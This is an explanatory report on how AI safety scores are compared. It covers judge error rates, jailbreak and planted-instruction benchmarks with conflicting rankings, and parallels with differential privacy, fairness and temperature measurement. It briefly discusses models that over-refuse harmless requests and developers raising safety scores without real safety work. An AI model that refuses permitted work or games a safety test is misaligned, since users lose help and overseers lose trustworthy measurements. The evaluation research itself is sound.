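The errors can also be large. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that the best panel of judges tested missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If those rates held for every system, one that never gave a hazardous response would still be expected to have about 38% of its responses marked unsafe. Doubling a system's true hazardous rate from 10% to 20% would raise its expected measured rate from 42% to 47%. The paper warns against reading the unsafe rates as precise. The benchmark grades systems against a fixed reference so that errors common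 to all of them partly cancel, but the paper notes that the errors may differ between systems, which would make the cancelling uneven.

A judge's errors distort a safety score more when an attack is allowed many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent. If an attack counts as successful when the judge flags any of 392 responses, even a perfectly safe system has an expected attack success rate of 98%.

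Measuring a judge's error rate requires a definition of harm, because the definition determines which judgments are correct. Using several judges doesn't remove this requirement. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found kinds of harmful behaviour on which a panel of AI judges agreed almost unanimously but still failed to match human labels.

The requests can be as much of a problem as the judge. The 160 requests in the study of 17 attack methods were supposed to be ones that a chatbot should refuse under its provider's rules. Yet they "succeeded" between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, when sent once with no attack, and more than 80% of the time in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found one that asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they thought answering would clearly break OpenAI's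 policy in one case, clearly not break it in two, and be borderline in seven. A model that refuses harmless questions scores better on such a list than one that answers them, so the scores partly reflect how cautious the models are.

### How often benchmark makers define their target

Two large reviews suggest that loose definitions are common beyond these examples. Yu and colleagues coded 210 safety benchmarks by hand, using categories from risk management and measurement theory. They found that the benchmarks relied heavily on pass-or-fail rates and that only 79 (38%) based their definitions or proxy measures on an established framework, an external regulation or a social standard. They describe the exact counts as indicative because the coding involved judgement.

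The 38% is the more worrying finding for anyone comparing systems. A pass-or-fail rate is a good measure if everyone knows what counts as a pass. When each benchmark's makers decide this for themselves, scores of 90% on one benchmark and 80% on another may not measure the same behaviour. Yu and colleagues also found that 68% of the benchmarks test a single question and answer in isolation, so a pass usually doesn't cover anything that develops over a conversation.

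In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied language model benchmarks in general, of which safety benchmarks are a minority. Starting from papers at six leading conferences, they selected 445 benchmarks and divided them among 29 expert reviewers. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered 48% of those definitions contested, which leaves about 41% of the benchmarks with a definition that was both stated and widely accepted. "Harmlessness" was one of the reviewers' examples of a contested target. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so many of the reported differences could be noise.

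The reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This suggests that judging whether a definition is contested is also hard, and other reviewers could arrive at different percentages.

### Benchmarks with the same name and different rankings

Neither review shows that loosely defined benchmarks rank systems wrongly. One way to investigate is to check whether benchmarks that share a stated target rank the same models similarly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, did this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, keeping 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. They grouped the benchmarks by stated concept and compared rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is +1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses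 the other.

Benchmarks for the same ability, such as reasoning, tended to rank the models similarly, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often didn't. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations were often near zero or negative, so a model that looked less biased than another model on one bias benchmark could easily look more biased on a different one. A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or an AI judge, predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

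The bias benchmark BBQ shows how this can happen. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype or may just be bad at reasoning, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish the two. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks.

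Desai and colleagues caution that a weak correlation between two bias benchmarks could mean that one of them is badly made, or that their makers meant different things by "bias" and each measured their own version well. When the stated concept is vague, nobody can tell which. This may be the best practical argument for agreeing on a definition first, because a disagreement between two tests is then a fault that somebody can look for and fix.

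Their results on refusal support this. A model can be too willing to help with harmful requests or too quick to refuse harmless ones. Refusal benchmarks couldn't detect the second problem, called over-refusal, so researchers built separate benchmarks for it. Models that do well on refusal tend to do badly on over-refusal, and the over-refusal benchmarks give consistent results. A fairly simple distinction, stated in words, was enough for researchers to measure the two properties separately.

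Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran a smaller check with twelve newer models and four agent benchmarks. Overall agreement among the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings). Random rankings would agree at least that well 94% of the time. Grok 4.20 scored worst on AgentHarm and best on AgentDojo, another test of resistance to planted instructions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the best on AgentHarm and tied for worst on AgentDojo.

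A model may well refuse harmful tasks and still fall for planted instructions, so those reversals needn't be contradictions. The AgentDojo and InjecAgent results are harder to explain, because both benchmarks test resistance to planted instructions. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had attack success rates of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent. The attacks may differ in difficulty, but it is odd enough for models to fail all 250 cases in one test and resist all 50 in the other that it is also worth checking the scoring for errors. A buyer who saw only one of the two scores would have no reason to suspect either explanation.

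Twelve models are also too few to prove that the rankings are unrelated. Wang and colleagues found that small groups can mislead when they ran four agent benchmarks on up to 22 models, using the official code and scoring, though not every model could complete every benchmark. Across 18 models, the correlation between recognising harmless records on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm was +0.02. Early on, with only seven models, it had been −0.64, and models that avoided false alarms had seemed more willing to do harm. A quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

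The rankings still disagreed with the larger group. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, at 0.89, but the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, at 0.04. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect weak capability, since an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Whether a failed attempt should get that credit depends on the definition of safety. A company deploying this model might not care why the harm didn't happen, but anyone predicting how a more capable successor will behave would need to know whether the model refused or failed.

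Wang and colleagues don't think the disagreement invalidates any of the benchmarks, since each tests a different behaviour. The mistake is to substitute one for another, which happens whenever somebody reports a single number as an agent's safety. They also found agreement between two tests that both score compliance with harmful requests. AgentHarm and a separate test of answers to forbidden questions had a correlation of +0.72 across 19 models after an adjustment for general knowledge. The uncertainty is wide, from +0.17 to +0.97, and this is only one pair of tests, but the result is what one would expect if a shared target makes scores comparable.

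Their most striking result concerns a program that does no thinking at all. R-Judge's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that get the label). If a program labels everything unsafe, its recall is 1 and its precision equals π, the share of records that really are unsafe, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program's F1 is 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The test is meant to measure whether a model can make that distinction, and a program that always answers "unsafe" doesn't make it at all. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the program 0.5, the same as guessing. The formula for F1 is exact, and people can see its fault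 only by comparing it with a statement of what the test is for.

### Scores that rise with general ability

When the target is vague, a safety score can also drift towards measuring whatever is easiest to improve. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised this worry about an earlier generation of models in *Safetywashing*. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests into one general score, weighted to capture the most variation between models, and correlated it with each safety benchmark. The correlation was 82% for ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement, and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Pairs of ability tests had an average correlation of 68%, so these two safety benchmarks were at least as closely related to general ability as ordinary ability tests were to one another. A developer could therefore raise both scores by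 training a larger model and report the increase as progress on safety.

Results differed on other benchmarks. For example, larger and more capable models were generally more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear (a correlation of −67% between capability and resistance to such flattery). Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict a benchmark's group from its description.

Calibration is a clear example of a term with more than one measure. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Across language models, one common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root mean squared calibration error, had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score also depends on how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, so it improves when the model knows more. Two teams could compare the same pair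 of models on "calibration", choose different measures and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

A safety score that rises with ability may be good or bad, depending on how safety is defined. Ren and colleagues want safety research to mean work that improves safety beyond what greater ability brings anyway. By that standard, the ETHICS score is a poor guide because it rises with ability. Khlaaf, however, defines safety as a system not harming its surroundings. If better vision stops a self-driving car from hitting people, the car is safer by that definition, and a good safety score should rise.

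The relationship between ability and safety may also be unstable. Among the models Wang and colleagues tested, knowledge was almost unrelated to resisting attempts to extract forbidden answers (+0.08 across 21 models), but the correlation was +0.34 in a larger group of 41. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40. Both differences could be due to chance, so the 2024 figures are a poor basis for assuming how ability and safety relate in current models.

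### How much definition a comparison needs

Two scores can support the claim that one system is safer than another only if they estimate the same quantity, or quantities with a stated relationship. Otherwise, we can't tell what the difference between the scores measures. This applies to attack success rates, bias scores and risk estimates derived from them.

A shared definition isn't enough by itself, as the "hibiscus" count showed. Even with a sensible definition, the judge's errors, the choice of requests or the number of models tested can reverse a ranking.

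A shared definition doesn't have to be mathematical. In the framework of Chouldechova and colleagues, the standard for a harmful response can be an expert's ruling on whether it breaks a written policy. A hospital could define its target as the share of patients' questions for which a chatbot recommends more than the national formulary's maximum dose. It would draw the questions at random from last year's enquiries, collect one response to each, and have two pharmacists check every answer. This definition specifies what counts as a failure, which questions matter, the test conditions and the number of tries. Two chatbots tested this way would have comparable scores, at least for that hospital and that kind of mistake.

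A definition in ordinary language must be precise enough to make safety scores comparable. If seven out of ten cases are borderline under a policy, that suggests its wording is too loose. Bean and colleagues recommend stating what a term excludes as well as what it covers, and measuring its parts separately when it has several. Both take little work compared with building a benchmark, and measuring the parts separately would have kept refusal and over-refusal distinct from the start.

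Perrier makes the most demanding version of the case, but accepts that researchers seldom start with a crisp set of axioms for something like interpretability. They usually collect data first and look for patterns with statistical models. A rough test can therefore be a reasonable way to work towards a definition, even though its scores can't yet support a ranking.

People may also be unable to agree on a definition, because they disagree about what counts as harm. Yu and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers say whose values their judgements reflect, and that they treat systematic disagreement between groups as information instead of noise. Two groups with different definitions could rank the same two systems in opposite orders, and each ranking could be correct under that group's definition.

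## What happened when privacy and fairness were given formal definitions?

Privacy and fairness were once about as vague as "safer" is now. Computer scientists have since defined both exactly. Researchers in private data analysis have largely settled on one definition, differential privacy, but fairness has several, and a system usually can't satisfy all of them at once.

### One person's effect on the output

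One early definition measured privacy by the amount of random noise in each value. It ignored what an attacker could infer from knowing how such values are usually distributed. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, instead asked how much one person's data can change what a procedure releases. In their definition, a randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's data, and any possible output t,

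Pr[M(x) = t] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = t]

If ε is close to 0, the output is almost equally likely whatever that person's data contain, so it reveals very little about them.

Differential privacy uses a ratio of probabilities because a standard measure of statistical distance can be tiny even when a procedure exposes someone's data. Suppose a procedure picks one of a million people at random and publishes that person's record. Changing one record alters the distribution of outputs by only one part in a million on the standard measure, so the procedure looks very private even though it always exposes somebody. With a ratio, the procedure fails the definition. The probability of publishing Alice's real record is one in a million if the database contains it and zero if the database contains a different record for her, so no finite ε is large enough to bound the ratio.

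Randomised response, an old survey technique for embarrassing questions, shows how to calculate ε. Each respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A respondent therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4 if that is the true answer and 1/4 if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

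Researchers can still estimate the share q of people whose truthful answer is "yes". The expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + q/2, so if 40% say "yes", the estimate of q is 30%.

If the same person answers twice with fresh coins, two "yes" answers have probability 9/16 when the truth is "yes" and 1/16 when it is "no". The ratio is now 9, and ε = ln 9 = 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.2. An attacker who started at even odds could be 75% sure after one "yes" and 90% sure after two. In general, the total ε of separate releases is at most the sum of their ε values, a property called composition.

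### Comparing unlike systems on one number

The definition doesn't depend on how a system works. A server that holds everyone's true answers can add random noise to the number of "yes" answers before publishing it. With the right amount of noise, ε = ln 3, so the published count has the same guarantee as a coin-flip answer, although respondents have to trust the server with their true answers.

Differential privacy also applies to machine learning, where the output is a trained model. Because the definition concerns the probabilities of different outputs, ε describes the training method and not any single model. Differential privacy resembles Leech and colleagues' definition of robustness for learners, in which similar datasets should lead to similar hypotheses, but it avoids most of the choices that made their definition hard to apply. The distance between datasets is the number of people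 whose data differ. The definition compares only how likely each set of network weights is under the two datasets, so nobody has to decide how similar two sets of weights are.

This makes it possible to compare a logic learner with a neural network, though the logic learner doesn't always do better. In the happiness example, a learner that always picks the shortest rule returns one rule if Claire is in the data and a different one if she isn't. Because its choice involves no randomness, it isn't differentially private for any finite ε.

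For neural networks, the standard private training method is DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence on each training step and adds noise. Its guarantee adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Because the formal definition quantifies privacy, researchers can measure how much accuracy is lost at a given level of it. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results up to 2022 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The best accuracy was only 60% at an ε of about 1, and exceeding 80% required an ε of about 8, while networks trained without privacy exceeded 99%.

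The number also allows comparisons between organisations. According to Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, Microsoft published statistics on US broadband coverage with ε = 0.2, and LinkedIn estimates its users' race and ethnicity with ε = 4.5. Both figures cover all of one user's data in the system. That data can multiply the probability of any output by at most 1.2 for Microsoft and 90 for LinkedIn, so Microsoft's guarantee is much stronger.

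### What counts as one person's data

A smaller ε doesn't always mean a stronger guarantee, because systems protect different amounts of data. Google once gave researchers counts of trips made by 300 million Google Maps users. The resulting paper reported ε = 0.66 and said that an attacker trying to tell whether someone was in the data could beat a random guess by at most about 16%. That follows from the definition, since an attacker who starts at 50% can reach at most

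e^0.66 / (1 + e^0.66) ≈ 66%

In *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice*, Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022) objected that this protects only one trip. Allowing for up to 70 different trips a week, they put the weekly limit at 70 × 0.66 = 46.2, and the limit for the year of data at about 2,400. When they simulated the attack on another mobility dataset, it was right 70.5% of the time for people with three different trips. For one of the three researchers, who had made 32 different trips in a week, the result would have been about 95% certain.

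Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022) replied that the 0.66 covered whether a person had gone from one area to another in a particular week, and agreed that they should have been more specific. They thought the real loss was smaller than the critics estimated, partly because some trips would count as the same trip on their map. They also thought it was unrealistic to assume an attacker who knows everyone else's data, and the critics had already conceded that this was probably true.

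The two sides still disagreed about the informal claim that the data were "anonymous for all practical purposes", which has no formula. Neither disputed the noise or the privacy formula, and once they had identified the unit, anyone could multiply 0.66 by a number of trips.

Privacy protection can change even when ε stays the same. Desfontaines reports that Wikipedia's page-view statistics for 2015 to early 2017 protect up to 300 page views a day with ε = 1, while those for the next six years protect only up to 30 with the same ε. Someone who viewed 300 pages in a day is therefore covered by ε = 1 in the first period but only by ε = 10 in the second.

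Specialists seem to know that ε alone is not enough to judge a use of differential privacy. In *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) asked 16 practitioners to pick out good and poor examples from 21 real uses. The practitioners mostly judged ε together with the unit it protected. Some also considered who could see the raw data and whether the project was worth doing.

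### How small should ε be?

The definition doesn't specify an acceptable ε, which Dwork and colleagues called "a parameter chosen by policy" in 2006. Twenty years later, Dwork says general audiences still always start by asking how to choose ε, according to Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database*.

Theorists often recommend an ε of about 1, according to OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys*, but the values used in practice vary far more. Apple uses ε = 16 per user per day when it collects new words that people type, which allows a probability ratio of almost nine million. Desfontaines notes that Apple also removes identifiers and shuffles the data, and that an analysis including these steps would probably give a better guarantee.

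A formal definition can rank two guarantees without showing whether either is good enough. NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines for evaluating claims of differential privacy because a lack of standards makes vendors' promises hard to assess.

### Proven limits and measured leaks

The reported ε is usually a proven upper limit, and the true value may be lower. To find out how much lower, researchers attack the system. In a typical audit, they train many models, some with and some without a canary, which is a planted example such as a mislabeled photograph. They then try to tell from each model whether its training data included the canary.

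Suppose they correctly detect the canary in 30% of the models that trained on it, and wrongly detect it in 1% of the others. Ignoring δ and sampling error, ε must be at least ln(0.30/0.01) ≈ 3.4, so a developer's claim that ε is 2 would be wrong.

*Beyond Membership* (2025) reports that the first such audit of DP-SGD, in 2019, found a large gap between the proven limit and the measured leakage. Stronger attacks later closed much of that gap. Modi and colleagues say that audits now often come within 30% of the proven limit, even when the attacker sees only the final model. This is good evidence that the proofs aren't just too cautious, although many audits, including their own, use statistical shortcuts that can inflate the leakage estimate.

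Other results make ε look less reliable for ranking systems. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) reports that training runs with the same ε and δ but different settings, such as the learning rate, can leak significantly different amounts of information. Modi and colleagues built a version of DP-SGD that regularly drops the examples that look most unusual under the model. It has the same proven limit on leakage as the ordinary version, but its measured leakage was close to zero in their main tests.

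Lower measured leakage doesn't prove that the method with the filter is more private. The filter removes examples like mislabelled photographs, so audits that rely on them may miss leaks of more ordinary data. The team also designed canaries to get past the filter and still measured less leakage than with ordinary DP-SGD. They conclude that either the true ε is lower than the theory predicts or researchers need better tests.

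If two methods have proven upper limits on privacy loss of 4 and 8, the second may still leak less. We can be certain that the first is more private only if an audit shows that the second leaks more than 4, with the same unit and δ. Privacy researchers can therefore say what evidence would settle the comparison, which isn't possible with most safety scores.

The proof also covers only the algorithm on paper, not the code. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, ran privacy software on pairs of datasets that differed in one record, keeping the random numbers the same. They then looked for changes in places that shouldn't depend on the data. Because the stated guarantees were exact, the researchers could check the software against them, and they found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries.

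### Two definitions of fairness that conflict

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool US courts used to predict reoffending, was biased. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as higher risk much more often than white people. The tool's maker replied that a high score was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Each side was using a reasonable definition of fairness.

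For a tool that labels people high or low risk, four quantities matter in each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of people who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk labels that prove correct.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders with a low-risk label.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk label.

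Predictive parity requires the same positive predictive value in every group. A similar requirement for numerical scores is good calibration within each group. The equal error rates criterion requires the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate in every group.

In a group of N people, the tool correctly labels p(1 − FNR)N of them high risk. For each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong high-risk labels, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

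FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool's high-risk labels are all correct or all wrong.

Suppose a tool for predicting reoffending has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and that 50% of group A and 20% of group B reoffend. In group A, the tool correctly labels 400 of the 500 reoffenders as high-risk and wrongly labels 100 of the other 500 people, a false positive rate of 20%. In group B, it correctly labels 160 of the 200 reoffenders and wrongly labels 40 of the other 800 people, a false positive rate of 5%. People who don't reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be labelled high-risk in group A as in group B.

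A designer can fix that only by making something else unequal:

| What the designer equalises | High-risk labels that are correct | Reoffenders missed | Non-reoffenders labelled high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | A 80%, B 80% | A 20%, B 20% | A 20%, B 5% |
| FNR and FPR | A 80%, B 50% | A 20%, B 20% | A 20%, B 20% |
| PPV and FPR | A 80%, B 80% | A 80%, B 20% | A 5%, B 5% |

*Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain the dispute over COMPAS. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for numerical scores. If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a score calibrated in both groups can't also have the same average in each group among people who reoffend and the same average in each group among people who don't. More data or a better algorithm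 doesn't remove the conflict unless it makes prediction perfect.

### Did the formulas narrow the debate?

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes a common mistake called the formalism trap, in which people treat a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a social concept. Fairness also depends on procedure and context, and people can legitimately contest what it requires. In the example above, the formula doesn't cover whether defendants can challenge their scores, or whether a court should detain people for what others like them have done.

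Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many disputes over fairness definitions are really disputes about what fairness is. A designer who chooses a definition from the table takes a side in that dispute, perhaps without noticing. The data can hide other assumptions. If the records show arrests instead of crimes, and police watch one group more closely, the recorded base rates will differ even if the groups behave the same way.

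Differential privacy also doesn't cover everything that people may consider a privacy violation. If a study finds that smoking causes heart disease, an insurer may raise a smoker's premiums. Dwork and colleagues don't count this as a privacy violation, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's data. The smoker may still feel that the insurer has learned something private.

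The reply to these criticisms is that nobody could have found the conflict without the formulas. "A high-risk label should mean the same thing for everyone" and "innocent people should face the same risk of a wrong label" sound compatible, and a court could easily have promised both. The arithmetic shows that it usually can't keep both, so someone has to choose between them and defend the choice.

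This is good evidence that the definitions were useful, but it only partly answers the charge of formalism. The formulas revealed a choice between error rates but didn't settle whether error rates were the right thing to argue about. A court could avoid the formalism trap by using the formulas to check whether it kept its promises while still debating detention and the right to appeal.

### One winner or several rivals

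One definition of privacy probably won partly because the different parties could accept the same worst case, an attacker trying to learn about one person. The definition was also practical, because the privacy losses from separate analyses can be added to bound the total, and later processing of the output can't weaken the guarantee. In the COMPAS dispute, by contrast, the parties cared about different mistakes. A judge wants to know how often a high-risk label is correct, while a defendant who would not reoffend cares about the chance of being labeled high-risk.

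Some safety properties may end up with one definition that most people accept, as privacy did, and others with competing definitions, as fairness did. The same identity already applies to some safety properties. Suppose a filter catches 80% of harmful requests to a chatbot and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 20% of requests are harmful, 80% of its flags are correct, but if only 2% are harmful, about 25% of its flags are correct. A buyer who compared two such filters on different platforms by the share of correct flags could prefer one only because a larger share of its requests were harmful, even though the filters' error rates were identical.

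Two cases can't show how often either outcome occurs. But researchers needed only a few definitions and some algebra to find the conflict over fairness, so people can look for similar conflicts between definitions of a safety property before building benchmarks on those definitions.

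## Can systems be compared before their safety properties are defined?

Privacy researchers wrote a definition and then measured against it, but for temperature, measurement came first. *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, an encyclopedia article, notes that Galileo in 1592 and Fahrenheit about a century later measured temperature without any theory of moving molecules. People who want to compare AI systems on safety now, using rough tests, can cite that history, existing rankings of AI ability and the way engineers estimate risk.

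### Thermometers before a theory of temperature

Anyone checking an early thermometer faced a circular problem. The instrument shows the height of a column of fluid, and converting that height to a temperature requires knowing how the two are related. Finding that relation takes pairs of known heights and known temperatures, but nobody had the temperatures yet. Safety testers face the same problem, because to learn how a refusal rate relates to harm, they would have to measure the harm some other way.

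The philosopher of science Hasok Chang wrote a book about how people got out of this circle. According to NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*, Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman graduated thermometers by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another". The way out had several stages:

1. People could feel that some things were hotter than others.
2. They built thermoscopes, tubes of fluid that showed which of two things was hotter but gave no numbers. These mostly agreed with the senses, and then corrected them. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold, but a thermoscope shows a single temperature.
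3. With thermoscopes they looked for fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Putting numbers on two of these produced a scale.

Chang calls this epistemic iteration. Each stage relies on the results of the one before but can also overturn them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes the result as mutual refinement, in which scientists jointly improve their answers to what a quantity is and what counts as measuring it, because they can't settle either question first.

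The fixed points used to calibrate thermometers were unreliable for a long time. Early candidates included the temperatures of melting butter, deep cellars and blood. Boiling water seemed better, but Gay-Lussac found in 1812 that it boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and 100.0°C in a metal one. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then boiled at 112°C. The temperature of steam varied less because ordinary air contains enough dust for steam to condense on, though nobody knew this was the reason until about 1880.

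Thermometers that agreed at both fixed points still disagreed in between. Where mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water 26. According to NYU's notes, in 1847 Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, which required almost no theory of heat. Mercury thermometers failed. At 350° on the air thermometer, two made with different glass read 360.5° and 354°. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees, so Regnault used air.

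### Fixed points for safety

Yu and colleagues observe that safety metrics have no counterpart to the freezing point of water, but people could try to make one. A laboratory could publish a model's weights and fix its settings, the requests and the judge, so that every other laboratory could run the same test. If two laboratories got different scores, they would know that their procedures differed. A scale of harmful replies could run from a program that refuses everything to a model trained to comply with everything.

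These anchors would help catch errors in procedure, but they would fix only the models' weights. The share of successful attacks against a frozen model still rises when people invent better attacks. Thermometer makers could remove causes of variation by fixing the air pressure or using steam, whereas attackers deliberately keep adding new ones.

Learning systems also differ from water in that they can be trained to pass the test. If careful training makes models both safe and good at a safety benchmark, the benchmark is informative at first. But Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* warns that a developer can then find a way to raise the score without the careful training, so that the score no longer indicates safety.

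Regnault's test carries over to AI much better, because researchers can run several tests of one property and see whether they agree. The over-refusal benchmarks described earlier agree with each other, but AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the two tests of planted instructions, don't. *On Inventing Temperature and the realness of properties*, by a staff member at the AI evaluation organisation METR, treats agreement between differently designed measures as evidence that they share a single cause. The post also notes that agreement isn't proof, because two distinct properties can rise and fall together over the tested range.

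Supporters of "definition first" have a good reply to the temperature story, which is that people had thermoscopes and broadly agreed that fire is hotter than ice before they had numbers for temperature. That is the order Perrier asks for, and getting it required no theory of heat. With safety, by contrast, people can see the same three scores for the same three models and still disagree about which is safest.

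Iteration can also fail. NYU's notes compare it to Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly improving a guess and may never converge if the first guess is bad. Even when iteration succeeded, it took 154 years to get from Halley's complaint to Regnault's results. The history is therefore good evidence that people can start measuring before they have a theory, but weak evidence that they can do so without agreeing on how to order the clear cases.

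### Ability scores without a definition of ability

Psychologists often measure traits that nobody can observe or define exactly, such as English comprehension. They use item response theory, which infers the trait from a pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, each person has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b, and P is the chance of a correct answer:

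ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

When a person's ability θ equals a question's difficulty b, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The chance rises to 73% when ability is higher by 1 and to 88% when it is higher by 2. Software picks the values of θ and b that best predict everybody's answers. Two people who took different tests can be compared if enough others took both.

Pairwise ranking uses the same formula but replaces the question with a second system. The chance that people prefer A's answer to B's depends on θ_A − θ_B, much as the expected result of a chess game depends on the difference between the players' ratings.

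Epoch AI, a research group, uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so the scale has no natural zero and ratios between scores are meaningless. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale with two chosen anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium) at 150. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, with GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level. If the model behind the index is right, Fable 5.2 is further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

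METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours. Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that researchers first record how long human experts take to complete various tasks. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and report the task length at which it reaches a threshold, usually 50%. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Hours have a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one model can do tasks twice as long as another can, but saying that it is twice as able would need a further argument.

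The choice of threshold can decide the ranking. Suppose a model with horizon h succeeds on a task of length t with probability

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β controls how quickly success falls off. Model A has a horizon of 27 hours and β = 1, while model B has 16 hours and β = 2. At 50% reliability, A is ahead. At 80%, A manages tasks of 6.75 hours and B manages 8. Someone who can cheaply check and repeat the work might prefer A, and someone who can't might prefer B.

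People learn a lot from both scales, though neither organisation began with a formal definition of capability. Both scales still depend on choices that a definition would make explicit. When METR replaced some of its tasks, it accepted a slight change in the quantity being estimated, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says the process showed the importance of defining the distribution of tasks. Notes titled *Epoch AI* report that Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and that the two versions share too few results for their scores to be comparable.

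A single number may also not be enough to compare systems' capabilities. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with Human* (2026) refitted the index and found separate axes for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. Models had passed every human tier on scientific knowledge, but human experts still led on fluid intelligence.

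### Why nobody has built the same scale for safety

The Rasch model has a consequence that people can check. If one model is more able than another by some amount, the gap in log odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), should be the same on every question. Wang and colleagues' scores for two models, given earlier, allow a rough version of this check if each benchmark counts as one question:

| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Gap in log odds |
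|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge: harmless records recognised | 0.92 | 0.72 | +1.5 |
| InjecAgent: planted instructions resisted | 0.71 | 0.90 | −1.3 |

No single pair of safety values produces both gaps. Software run on these data would still return two numbers, but they would predict both results badly.

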